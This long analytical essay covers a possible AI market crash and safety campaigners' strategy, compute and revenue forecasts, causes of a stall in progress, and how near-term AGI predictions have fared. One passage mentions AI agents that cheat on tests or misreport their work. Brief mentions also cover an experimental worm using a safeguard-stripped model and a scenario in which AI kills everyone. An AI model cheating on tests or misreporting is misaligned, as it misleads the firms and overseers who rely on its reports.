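Remmelt expects safety groups to waste the opportunity. Many of their leading people advise companies and governments from the inside. He thought this approach was already failing in 2025, by which time OpenAI had closed its "superalignment" team and Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute. He describes the field as insular, short of people who can bring opposed groups together, and untrained in civil disobedience. Some possible allies also distrust it because it has worked with AI companies.

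He dismissed the inside approach too quickly, since METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the leading forecasts in 2026. But METR had no power to stop anything it found, and a company short of money might not invite evaluators back.

His alternative is to fund groups outside AI safety before a crash, so that more of their staff can work full time. He suggests voice actors, technology workers, Christian groups and investigators of corporate abuses, alongside Stop AI and PauseAI, which campaign against extinction risk. A politically varied coalition might keep AI from dividing left and right as climate change did. Experienced organisers would train these groups, since large movements take years to build and the opportunity may last only months.

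Laws would also need drafting. In a 2024 discussion, *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, Remmelt suggested premarket approval, under which developers would have to design each model for stated uses and independent auditors would check the developers' safety tests before release.

The plan has little detail. One reader, Seth Herd, asked what people were supposed to do, and Remmelt promised a summary of the organisers' plan within about a month. Seven months later, the sequence still did not include the summary.

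Remmelt found a way to make money arrive when it would be needed. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025) agreed that Remmelt would receive $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026 and pay $5,000 if it did not. Remmelt meant to give any winnings to a movement organiser. A crash required at least two of three results: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at the chip designer Nvidia. A commenter on the post worked out that both AI companies had passed their thresholds by early 2026, and Abramovitch asked for his $5,000. A large funder could copy the idea with investments that gain when AI shares fall, which would help if other donors had just lost their fortunes.

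### What followed the crash of 2008

Remmelt has in mind something very close to how the United States came to adopt financial reform after the 2008 crash. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and 22 months later the country adopted the Dodd-Frank Act, its largest overhaul of financial regulation since the 1930s. Part of the act was ready before the crash, because in 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, had proposed a federal agency to protect people from dangerous mortgages and credit cards, much as an existing agency protected them from dangerous toasters. After the crash, more than 200 consumer, labour and civil rights groups campaigned together for reform, and the act created the agency she had proposed, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

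The banks lobbied hard even though they had needed a public rescue. The Dodd-Frank bill passed the Senate 60 to 39 when Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Regulators then had to write nearly 400 rules, which took years and gave the banks many more chances to weaken them. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which was below the new threshold, failed in 2023.

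The comparison with 2008 is weakest on the cause of the crash. Reckless lending caused the 2008 crisis, in which millions of people lost their jobs or homes, so a law against reckless lending was an obvious response. If AI shares fall because AI earns less than investors hoped, the obvious response is to protect investors. Congress did this after the dot-com crash and the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts but did not restrict the internet. Campaigners would have to explain why a collapse in AI share prices justified limits on dangerous AI.

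### How weak the companies would be

Readers of *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* doubted that a crash would leave the companies weak. Mitchell Porter noted that Google has vast profits of its own, and that Microsoft and Amazon could rescue OpenAI and Anthropic. Knight Lee expected richer companies to buy any that failed. Remmelt agreed that OpenAI would probably shrink or find a buyer. If Microsoft bought it, the research team would have a richer owner with a more experienced lobbying operation, so a laboratory's failure would not necessarily help campaigners.

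Anthropic may not need rescuing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion in hand in October and raised another $81 billion in November by listing its shares. It has promised to spend $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, nearly all of it on computing, with about $71 billion due in the first year. If its sales halved to $40 billion a year and stayed there, its cash would cover the gap between sales and these commitments for a little over three years, ignoring salaries and other costs. Dodd-Frank took less time than that to pass, and Anthropic could afford to keep paying lobbyists for the whole period.

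Knight Lee also thought the companies would not all fail together, because one company's failure would move expected profits to its rivals. Remmelt replied that the whole industry depends on investors believing in future returns, so a failure at one leading company would spread. In October, when investors learned that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion below expectations, Nvidia's shares fell 2.9% in a day and Broadcom's fell 4.4%. Six weeks later, Anthropic completed the largest share listing in history and ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). This fits Knight Lee's account, but it was a mild test because OpenAI had only missed a target and was nowhere near bankruptcy.

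Customers are another source of strength for AI companies. Knight Lee expected people to keep using AI through a crash, and by May 2025 Remmelt accepted that most might keep paying even if investment slumped. In the year to September 2026, about 250 customers each spent at least $10 million with Anthropic. Firms that have rebuilt their work around AI would oppose rules that took it away, even if AI companies' share prices had crashed.

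### Whether people would still want restrictions

A crash could also remove the sense of urgency. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a ban on building data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* quotes Sanders as saying that AI is the start of "the most profound technological revolution in world history". That claim would be hard to make while leading AI companies were going bankrupt. A ban would also seem less urgent when few people were trying to build data centres.

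A crash may be the easiest time to pass a law limiting AI training. A ban on training runs ten times larger than any company can afford would cost the industry nothing that year, so companies would have little reason to fight it, and it would start to constrain them when investment recovered. This is a better argument for acting during a crash than public anger is, because it requires only a few determined legislators. They would still have to persuade colleagues to spend time on a danger that seemed to have gone away.

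Remmelt accepts that after a crash people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI, and that rules aimed specifically at AGI would be harder to pass, so he would have campaigners rely on other complaints. When Knight Lee predicted that only investors would be outraged, Remmelt listed people who were already angry, including artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and families targeted by deepfakes. Their complaints would probably persist, but those complaints lead to different laws from rules aimed at AGI. Artists might be satisfied with payment for their work, and a company that pays them can still train a more dangerous model.

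The drift could also affect the movement's aims. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* argues that organised public support changes what is politically feasible for politicians, even those who already agree with the campaigners. One of the main objections it lists to PauseAI's work is that a mass movement may polarise or turn against AI in general, and it says PauseAI has designed its structure to prevent this. A coalition assembled quickly from groups with other priorities would have less protection against these risks.

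Campaigners can find public support before a crash. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites an Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 72% of the British public said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. Campaigners lack a way to turn this mild preference into pressure on politicians, but they could work on that during a boom.

### Cheap computing power after a crash

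The programmer Vladimir Nesov raised a problem that Remmelt admitted he had overlooked. AI companies can cut research spending at short notice, but data centres need years of use to pay for themselves. In a crash, the supply of chips would exceed demand, and the price of computing would fall.

An invented example shows how far a crash could lower the price of computing. Suppose a data centre has to charge $3 an hour for one chip: $2.40 to recover the cost of the chips and buildings, and 60 cents for electricity and staff. When demand falls, the owner will accept anything above 60 cents, because the money for the chips and buildings is already spent. If the owner goes bankrupt, someone may buy the data centre for a tenth of what it cost. The new owner could break even at 84 cents an hour, 72% less than the original price. At that price, a laboratory that had spent 60% of its budget on computing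 could lose about 43% of its funding and still run the same experiments with the same staff.

Remmelt was more worried about what those experiments would be. During a boom, investors and managers want better versions of products that already sell. After a crash, that pressure would ease, and many researchers would have concluded that scaling the present design no longer worked. They could use the cheap computing to try new designs, some of which might need much less data and power. He thought this could last at least three years, until the chips wore out. The venture capital firm Sequoia had made a similar prediction and considered it good news for start-ups.

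Long-term contracts have changed who would benefit from a fall in computing prices. Some of Anthropic's agreements require it to pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it uses less, so it might keep paying the old price while newcomers paid the lower one. Those newcomers might have no safety staff and no dealings with regulators. There is no glut at present, and in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took a $5 billion charge because it had to buy scarce hardware at a premium.

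The restrictions Remmelt proposes are poorly suited to this danger. A limit on computing power would not restrict an efficient new design, and limits on data scraping would not affect a system that learned in simulations. Legislators could instead require anyone who buys a large bankrupt data centre to register and report what they train there. Campaigners could draft such a law now, though it would not help if Byrnes is right that a single graphics card may be enough for such a system.

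### A crash as evidence against the field

Other people hope a crash will change the minds of those who expect AGI soon. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post from late 2025, asks effective altruists to examine their beliefs as they did after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of their largest donors. Its author fears they will instead make excuses, perhaps by claiming that safety measures held AI back, or postpone their predicted date for AGI by another year. The post's complaint that generative AI made no profit is now outdated, since Anthropic reported operating income of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026.

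How much a crash should change anyone's mind depends on its cause. The author had found no sign that investors were counting on AGI, so a crash would mean that AI had disappointed at more ordinary work, which would be evidence against AGI arriving soon. But shares can also crash because companies borrowed too much or undercut each other's prices, even while the technology keeps improving.

Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. They also think a market crash has a 20% chance of happening if AGI is that close and a 50% chance if it isn't. After a crash, their estimate for AGI within ten years should fall to about 29%. If models were still improving quickly when prices fell, the two crash probabilities would be closer together, and the estimate should fall less.

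Restrictions also do more harm if the danger is remote. One reply to the post warned that even a well-reasoned pause could hold back economic growth and medical research if the AI it stopped would never have become dangerous. A crash makes it more likely that the danger is remote. Campaigners who take the evidence seriously would therefore favour rules that do little harm if AGI is far away, such as a limit on training runs larger than anyone can afford, over a ban on the models people already use.

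## What could stall progress, and what a stall would leave behind

A market crash could stall AI progress by cutting off funding, but progress could also stall with funding still available. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, today's methods may run out of data, and a government may order a halt. The cause matters for safety planning because it affects how long a stall lasts and how suddenly it ends.

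### Why computing power may grow more slowly

Until a few years ago, an AI company could rent enough chips for a leading model within days. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long a company must wait for more.

| Spending on computing | What the company needs | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
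| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the wait. Investors could pay for a thousandfold increase at once, but they are more likely to fund one step, see what the models earn, and then decide on the next. OpenAI's stock of computing was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, fast enough for a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer waits, Epoch AI expected that cluster around 2035. The delay could be much smaller. Epoch AI elsewhere puts the extra wait at eight months per tenfold increase and accepts that it might be four, and Elon Musk's company xAI built one of the largest data centres in 122 days.

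Companies have also run their chips for longer. Epoch AI found that training time for the largest language models had grown 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute. Runs can only usefully get so long, because a company that starts early has to use older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve fourfold a year, the amount that a run of *T* years can achieve by a fixed date is proportional to *T*e^(−1.4*T*), which is greatest when the run lasts 8.6 months. On Epoch AI's trend, companies reach that limit around May 2027, and after that they need more chips to keep up the pace.

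Reinforcement learning may have given another temporary boost. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of software tasks that AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. A company can make the fiftyfold increase from 1% to 50% of its budget only once. METR's November assessment of Anthropic found no sign of such a slowdown.

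### How flat spending stretches a forecast

Vladimir Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), estimates that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050. The largest training systems were becoming 3.55 times as powerful each year. Chips that gave more compute per dollar accounted for a factor of about 1.4, and higher spending for the rest. At that rate, a single training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought nobody would pay $770 billion unless AI had become an enormous commercial success by then.

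Growth of 3.55 times a year from 2022 to 2028 multiplies computing power by about 2,000. If spending then stays flat, computing power grows by a factor of only 1.4 a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes ln 2,000 / ln 1.4, or 22.6 years. The same formula works for other rates of spending. The table also shows the wait if AGI needs 100 times the training compute of 2028.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in computing | Wait for 100 times as much | Wait for 2,000 times as much |
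|---|---|---|---|
| 150% | 3.5 times | 3.7 years | 6.1 years |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 5.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 1.7 times | 8.9 years | 14.7 years |
| None | 1.4 times | 13.7 years | 22.6 years |

If spending stayed flat, this forecaster's date would move from 2031 to 2041. One commenter thought Nesov was too pessimistic about hardware, arguing that factories would keep expanding and chip designers would have to accept lower profits. At the commenter's growth rate of 1.56 times a year, the 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

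Better algorithms make a bigger difference. Epoch AI estimates that each year they triple what a given amount of computing can achieve. If that continued while spending stayed flat, matching the combined gains of 2022 to 2028 would take about ten years instead of 22. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four AI companies to estimate how far research effort can replace computing, but the results are inconclusive. Another commenter on Nesov's post guessed that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if companies stopped adding chips and staff. If so, a halt in spending growth in 2029 might not be obvious until 2031 or 2032.

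Nesov also expected text to run out. A model trained on the $140 billion system might ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, and he thought developers might have to repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times. Repeating text about five times works nearly as well as new text, but further repetition helps less. He suspected that reinforcement learning could not make up the shortfall because it mostly brought out abilities that pretrained models already had. In one study he cited, the original models solved more problems than the versions trained with reinforcement learning once both had enough attempts, somewhere between 8 and 400. His suspicion now seems wrong, because it is hard to believe that a model with only pretraining would have produced this year's mathematical proofs in a few hundred attempts.

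### Whether investors will keep paying

So far they are paying more than Nesov expected. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a TrendForce forecast that capital spending by nine large cloud companies in the United States and China will rise 106% to $957 billion in 2026 and another 60% to over $1.5 trillion in 2027. A $140 billion training system would take less than a tenth of the 2027 total, so it now looks affordable, but one costing $770 billion would still take half. The forecast also has growth slowing sharply in 2027, and if spending on training systems slowed in the same way, the second row of the table would apply.

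Goldman Sachs estimates that the five largest American cloud companies will need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales are running at about $130 billion a year. Much of that money goes to cloud companies, which also sell AI to other customers, so they could break even if sales keep growing but would fall well short if growth stopped.

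Fears of a crash are widespread. Economists at the University of Cambridge and London Business School used language models to score 170 years of articles in *The Economist* for signs of financial speculation. Their index put the chance of an AI bubble at 97% in September 2026, compared with 94% before the dot-com crash (Wilkins, 2026, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*). The 97% figure was the top of a range of estimates (The Intellectualist, 2026, *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*). The economists also found that the press warns of bubbles far too often. Even a bubble that certainly exists can last for years, so the study is a poor guide to when a crash would come.

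### Erdil's case for a long wait

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, expected AI's growth to slow but not necessarily stop. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI takes over all work that people can do remotely, and a 30% chance that it does so within ten.

Erdil's main measure was revenue. He estimated that people earn about $20 trillion a year from remote work and assumed that AI able to do all of it would bring in a similar sum. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But such growth rarely lasts. Internet companies' revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s and, after inflation, at most twice in the following 25 years. He therefore thought it most plausible that the growth rate would fall by about 30% with every doubling.

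Growth has since sped up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. Erdil's conclusion could still hold. Seven doublings would bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined $130 billion to about $17 trillion, close to his threshold. That would take three and a half years if every doubling took six months, but 13 years if only the first did and growth then slowed as he assumed, with the last doubling taking more than four years.

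Erdil also argued that AI would need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced. He estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁵ operations a second, 2,500 times the 4 × 10²¹ that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform at the end of 2024. At the recent growth rate of about 3.3 times a year, the chips' capacity would match that of the brains in 2031. He allowed 20 years, partly because he did not expect spending to keep growing so fast. Both his arguments therefore depend on when investment slows, unless AI can speed up its own development without many more chips. He gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would accelerate tenfold in this way within a decade.

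### Naam's doubts about self-improvement

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, also doubts that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he argues that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but like Cotra he thinks ideas get harder to find.

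He links to a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research, which improves the algorithms again. The loop is self-sustaining if progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips. On the paper's rough figures, making algorithms 1% more efficient raises an AI model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that increase must lead to at least 1% more research, or about 15% more per point.

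The actual gain was probably lower. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, but also that the gain per point is increasing. By their estimate, the loop would need to strengthen by less than a factor of two, a much smaller gap than in Naam's estimate.

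Naam wrote in September that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled. Cotra thinks this meets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy, which requires a doubling that the company can plausibly attribute to AI. Anthropic's staff now informally report a twelvefold gain. If that figure and the earlier fourfold one were accurate and comparable, and models had gained fewer than about seven points in between, the loop would have passed 15% per point. Neither figure is reliable enough to establish this, and human labour is only one part of research.

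METR's finding contradicts Naam's account of the pace more than his claim about a runaway loop, because Anthropic was also adding chips and staff. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts. Progress can become infinitely fast in finite time only if the time each trip around the loop takes shrinks toward zero, and training a large model still takes months. Slower acceleration could still be more than fast enough to be dangerous.

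### Halts by policy or war

People can stop progress even if the technology and the money would allow it to continue. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They estimate that cancellations over three years total $85 billion, which is small compared with this year's investment, so local protests alone are unlikely to cause a stall.

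A national or international moratorium could stall progress, but lifting it would risk a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If chips kept improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, the same budget would buy 29 times as much computing after ten years, and any algorithms researchers had found in the meantime would add to the jump. A moratorium therefore needs conditions for restarting and a limit on how fast companies may scale up afterwards.

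Pacing, which some AI leaders now favour, is milder. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) connects METR's finding to the demands for restraint. If a rule added three months to a six-month gap between generations of models, and each generation still brought the same improvement, progress would fall to two-thirds of its previous pace. A company that had doubled its pace would still be moving a third faster than before it accelerated. Safety researchers would gain some time, but they should not plan as if progress had stalled.

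A war over Taiwan would cut off new chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. Replacing its factories would take at least the four to five years in Epoch AI's table, and probably longer if many countries wanted the same equipment. Existing chips would keep working for some years, and companies could move them from serving customers to research. Computing capacity is growing 3.3 times a year, so about 70% of it is less than a year old, and companies would lose far more in expected growth than in present capacity. Progress would slow but not stop at once. Cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety would probably end.

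### What would remain after a stall

If the best AI never got better than it was in late 2026, firms would still give more work to agents that write software and handle confidential data, as Narayanan expects. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, doubts that AI will take off on its own, but in March he thought language models were already good enough for plenty of valuable office work. An agent that sometimes cheats on a test or misreports its work does more harm as more firms rely on it.

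Misuse could get worse for a while. Once the best models stopped improving, downloadable ones would soon catch up, as long as someone still paid to train them. Criminals could then run a model as capable as today's best on their own computers, with its safeguards removed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an experimental computer worm from researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions. The worm runs a downloadable model on the machines it infects and uses it to plan a different attack for each new target. No company can withdraw a downloadable model after release, so defenders would have to repair the systems it is used to attack.

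Some safety research would become easier because researchers could study one model for a decade. They could trace more of its internal workings, follow rare failures in real use and learn which safeguards prevent them. This would be some of the best evidence the field has had, but it would apply to a successor only if the two models worked in similar ways.

Other priorities would depend on the cause.

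| Cause of the stall | How it might end | Work to put first |
|---|---|---|
| Investors leave | New buyers take over cheap data centres | Keeping institutes open, and rules for the buyers |
| Chips and power take too long to build | Gradually, as construction catches up | Treaties, training and other slow projects |
| Today's methods stop improving | Suddenly, with a new paradigm | Theory that could apply to a successor |
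| Governments order a halt | When they agree to lift it, or someone breaks it | Verification and conditions for restarting |
| War cuts off chips | Over several years, as new factories open | Security, and contact between rival governments |

The causes of a stall would be hard to distinguish at first, and one could lead to another. If new models disappointed, investors would leave, and outsiders might blame a lack of funding even though the methods had failed first. AI companies would have the best evidence. If larger training runs still brought the expected gains but nobody would pay for them, progress could resume as soon as the money returned. If the gains had shrunk while spending was still rising, a change of paradigm would be more likely. Independent evaluators could warn the rest of the field if they had negotiated access to this data before the stall.

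This evidence favours working as if transformative AI will arrive soon, because computing is likely to grow fastest before about 2030. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience measures, which would be useful after any of these stalls.

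## How predictions of near-term AGI have fared

Working as if AGI will arrive soon means putting some trust in people who predict early dates, and people who made similar predictions in the past have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

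In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of human-level AI, the oldest from 1950, and found that more than a third expected it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions resembled amateurs', and failed predictions resembled those whose dates had not yet passed. Forecasters who predict AI in twenty years may well have retired by the time their predictions can be checked. Many recent forecasters have named dates two to five years away, so the years since 2023 provide a better test.

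### A warning in 2023 and a scenario in 2025

In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, worried that the campaign had succeeded too early. He thought AI that dangerous was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30. If so, by 2028 AI would have brought ordinary benefits and harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly just as the real danger was approaching. Politicians who had risked their reputations on it would be hard to persuade again.

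Ó hÉigeartaigh advised campaigners to admit that nobody knew when AGI would arrive, and not to celebrate winning a debate that they might lose again within five years. He also wanted them to work with researchers who study AI's present harms, because those researchers would quite likely look right by then. One reader replied that AI would still be advancing impressively in 2033, so few people would think anyone had raised a false alarm. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that this was plausible, even likely. Another reader expected people who benefited from apparently harmless AI to dismiss the warnings even more readily.

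Most of the public warnings of 2023, including the extinction statement and the open letter calling for a six-month pause, gave no dates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said smarter-than-human AI might be 5 to 20 years away, a range that runs to 2043.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI automates coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. It has one ending in which the AI kills everyone by the middle of 2030 and another in which people slow down in time to prevent this.

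A scenario has to give each event a date, and AI 2027 used the most likely year, or mode. Kokotajlo's median was later, at 2028, and Eli Lifland's was 2031. The two measures differ when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 15% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and this person is 80% sure AGI will not arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about this difference in November 2025, seven months after publication.

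### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, the system for routing questions to different versions of the model was broken, usage limits were tight and many users disliked the new personality. The model was not much larger than its predecessors, so there was little reason to expect a leap. GPT-5 fell exactly on METR's trend for the length of tasks that AI can complete, but most people concluded that AI was near its limits.

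Two days later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his reasons. He said these narratives had assumed that one model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models scored about the same on benchmarks, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths. He called this "Goldilocks", though Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that it could change. His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further and called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

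Sacks was right that no company had pulled far ahead of the others, but this hardly tested the forecasts he was attacking. *AI 2027* describes mid-2025 as a time of "Stumbling Agents", unreliable and often expensive, and predicts runaway progress two years later. In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, Mowshowitz compared Krishnan to someone who was warned in 1906 of a growing risk of war between the great powers and announced in 1911 that the danger had passed.

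The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, wrote in the New York Times that the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was finally breaking. Mowshowitz pointed out that Marcus himself expected AGI in roughly 8 to 15 years, which most readers of the article would not have guessed. A government that believed this forecast would still have had much to prepare for.

### Marcus's charge that the warnings backfired

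In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus accuses people who warned of imminent AGI of speeding up what they wanted to slow down. He argues that by saying language models would soon change the world, they gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the technology was vital to the country. He thinks this hype partly explains why Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, reacted so aggressively when Anthropic resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. OpenAI then signed a contract that Marcus calls weak and full of loopholes. He also fears that nobody will listen when real AGI approaches.

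Telling a government that a technology will decide the future gives it a reason to want that technology. But it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from safety researchers, because company leaders were making bolder claims to much larger audiences. Also, most of the companies' customers pay for help with work such as programming, and would do so even if nobody had mentioned AGI.

Marcus's case rests partly on the forecasts being badly wrong, and later progress has undermined that part. In mid-2025 he saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists except at menial work such as autocompleting code. That July, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted great progress by AI in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. Marcus was more accurate about short-term reliability.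 In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marks Marcus's forecast that no AI would complete more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025 as correct.

### Longer timelines, then shorter ones

After GPT-5, some of the forecasters moved their predictions to later dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives its two authors' median AGI forecasts since 2018. The last row of the table applies the change of about a year and a half that the group reported in its spring update.

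| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers made the AI Futures Project's forecast change in late 2025 look larger than it was. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with the early 2030s for AI that codes on its own. The project complained that such articles compared its old most likely year with its new median, and that several presented Lifland's settings in the group's online model as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by two to three years.

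Some of the table still supports the sceptics. Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and almost five years away in January 2026, so AGI came no closer on his forecast in three years, much as in the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected. Lifland's median does not fit that pattern, because it went from 39 years away in 2021 to nine in January 2026.

Coding agents improved faster that winter than either man expected. The AI Futures Project said in its spring update that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, whereas Kokotajlo had assumed five and a half. The latest Claude model also impressed him enough that he lowered the task length he thought AI would have to reach to fully automate coding, from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate.

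The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario puts the move from automated coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after its publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or between December 2027 and the middle of 2029.

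By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90%. They considered the scenario's account of early 2026 ("Coding Automation") very accurate and its account of mid-2026 less so. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort, which apparently had not happened. Their largest numerical error was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no rise. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, they moved their forecasts to much earlier dates.

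### Todd's scoring of the forecasters

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Several of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he joined in August 2025. In most of his own forecasts there, he predicted faster progress than the panel did.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
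| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
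| Largest AI company's annualised revenue | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a reader who took "in six months" from a chief executive to mean in six to 18 months would have done quite well. Todd himself underestimated progress in mathematics, giving AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. In October 2026 he wrote that it seemed to have solved one the month before, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. He may have been too optimistic only about revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion across the leading companies by the end of 2026.

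Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When steady progress keeps doubling a low score, the same amount of progress that raises it from 2% to 4% later raises it from 10% to 20%, but he had expected it to rise from 10% to about 12%.

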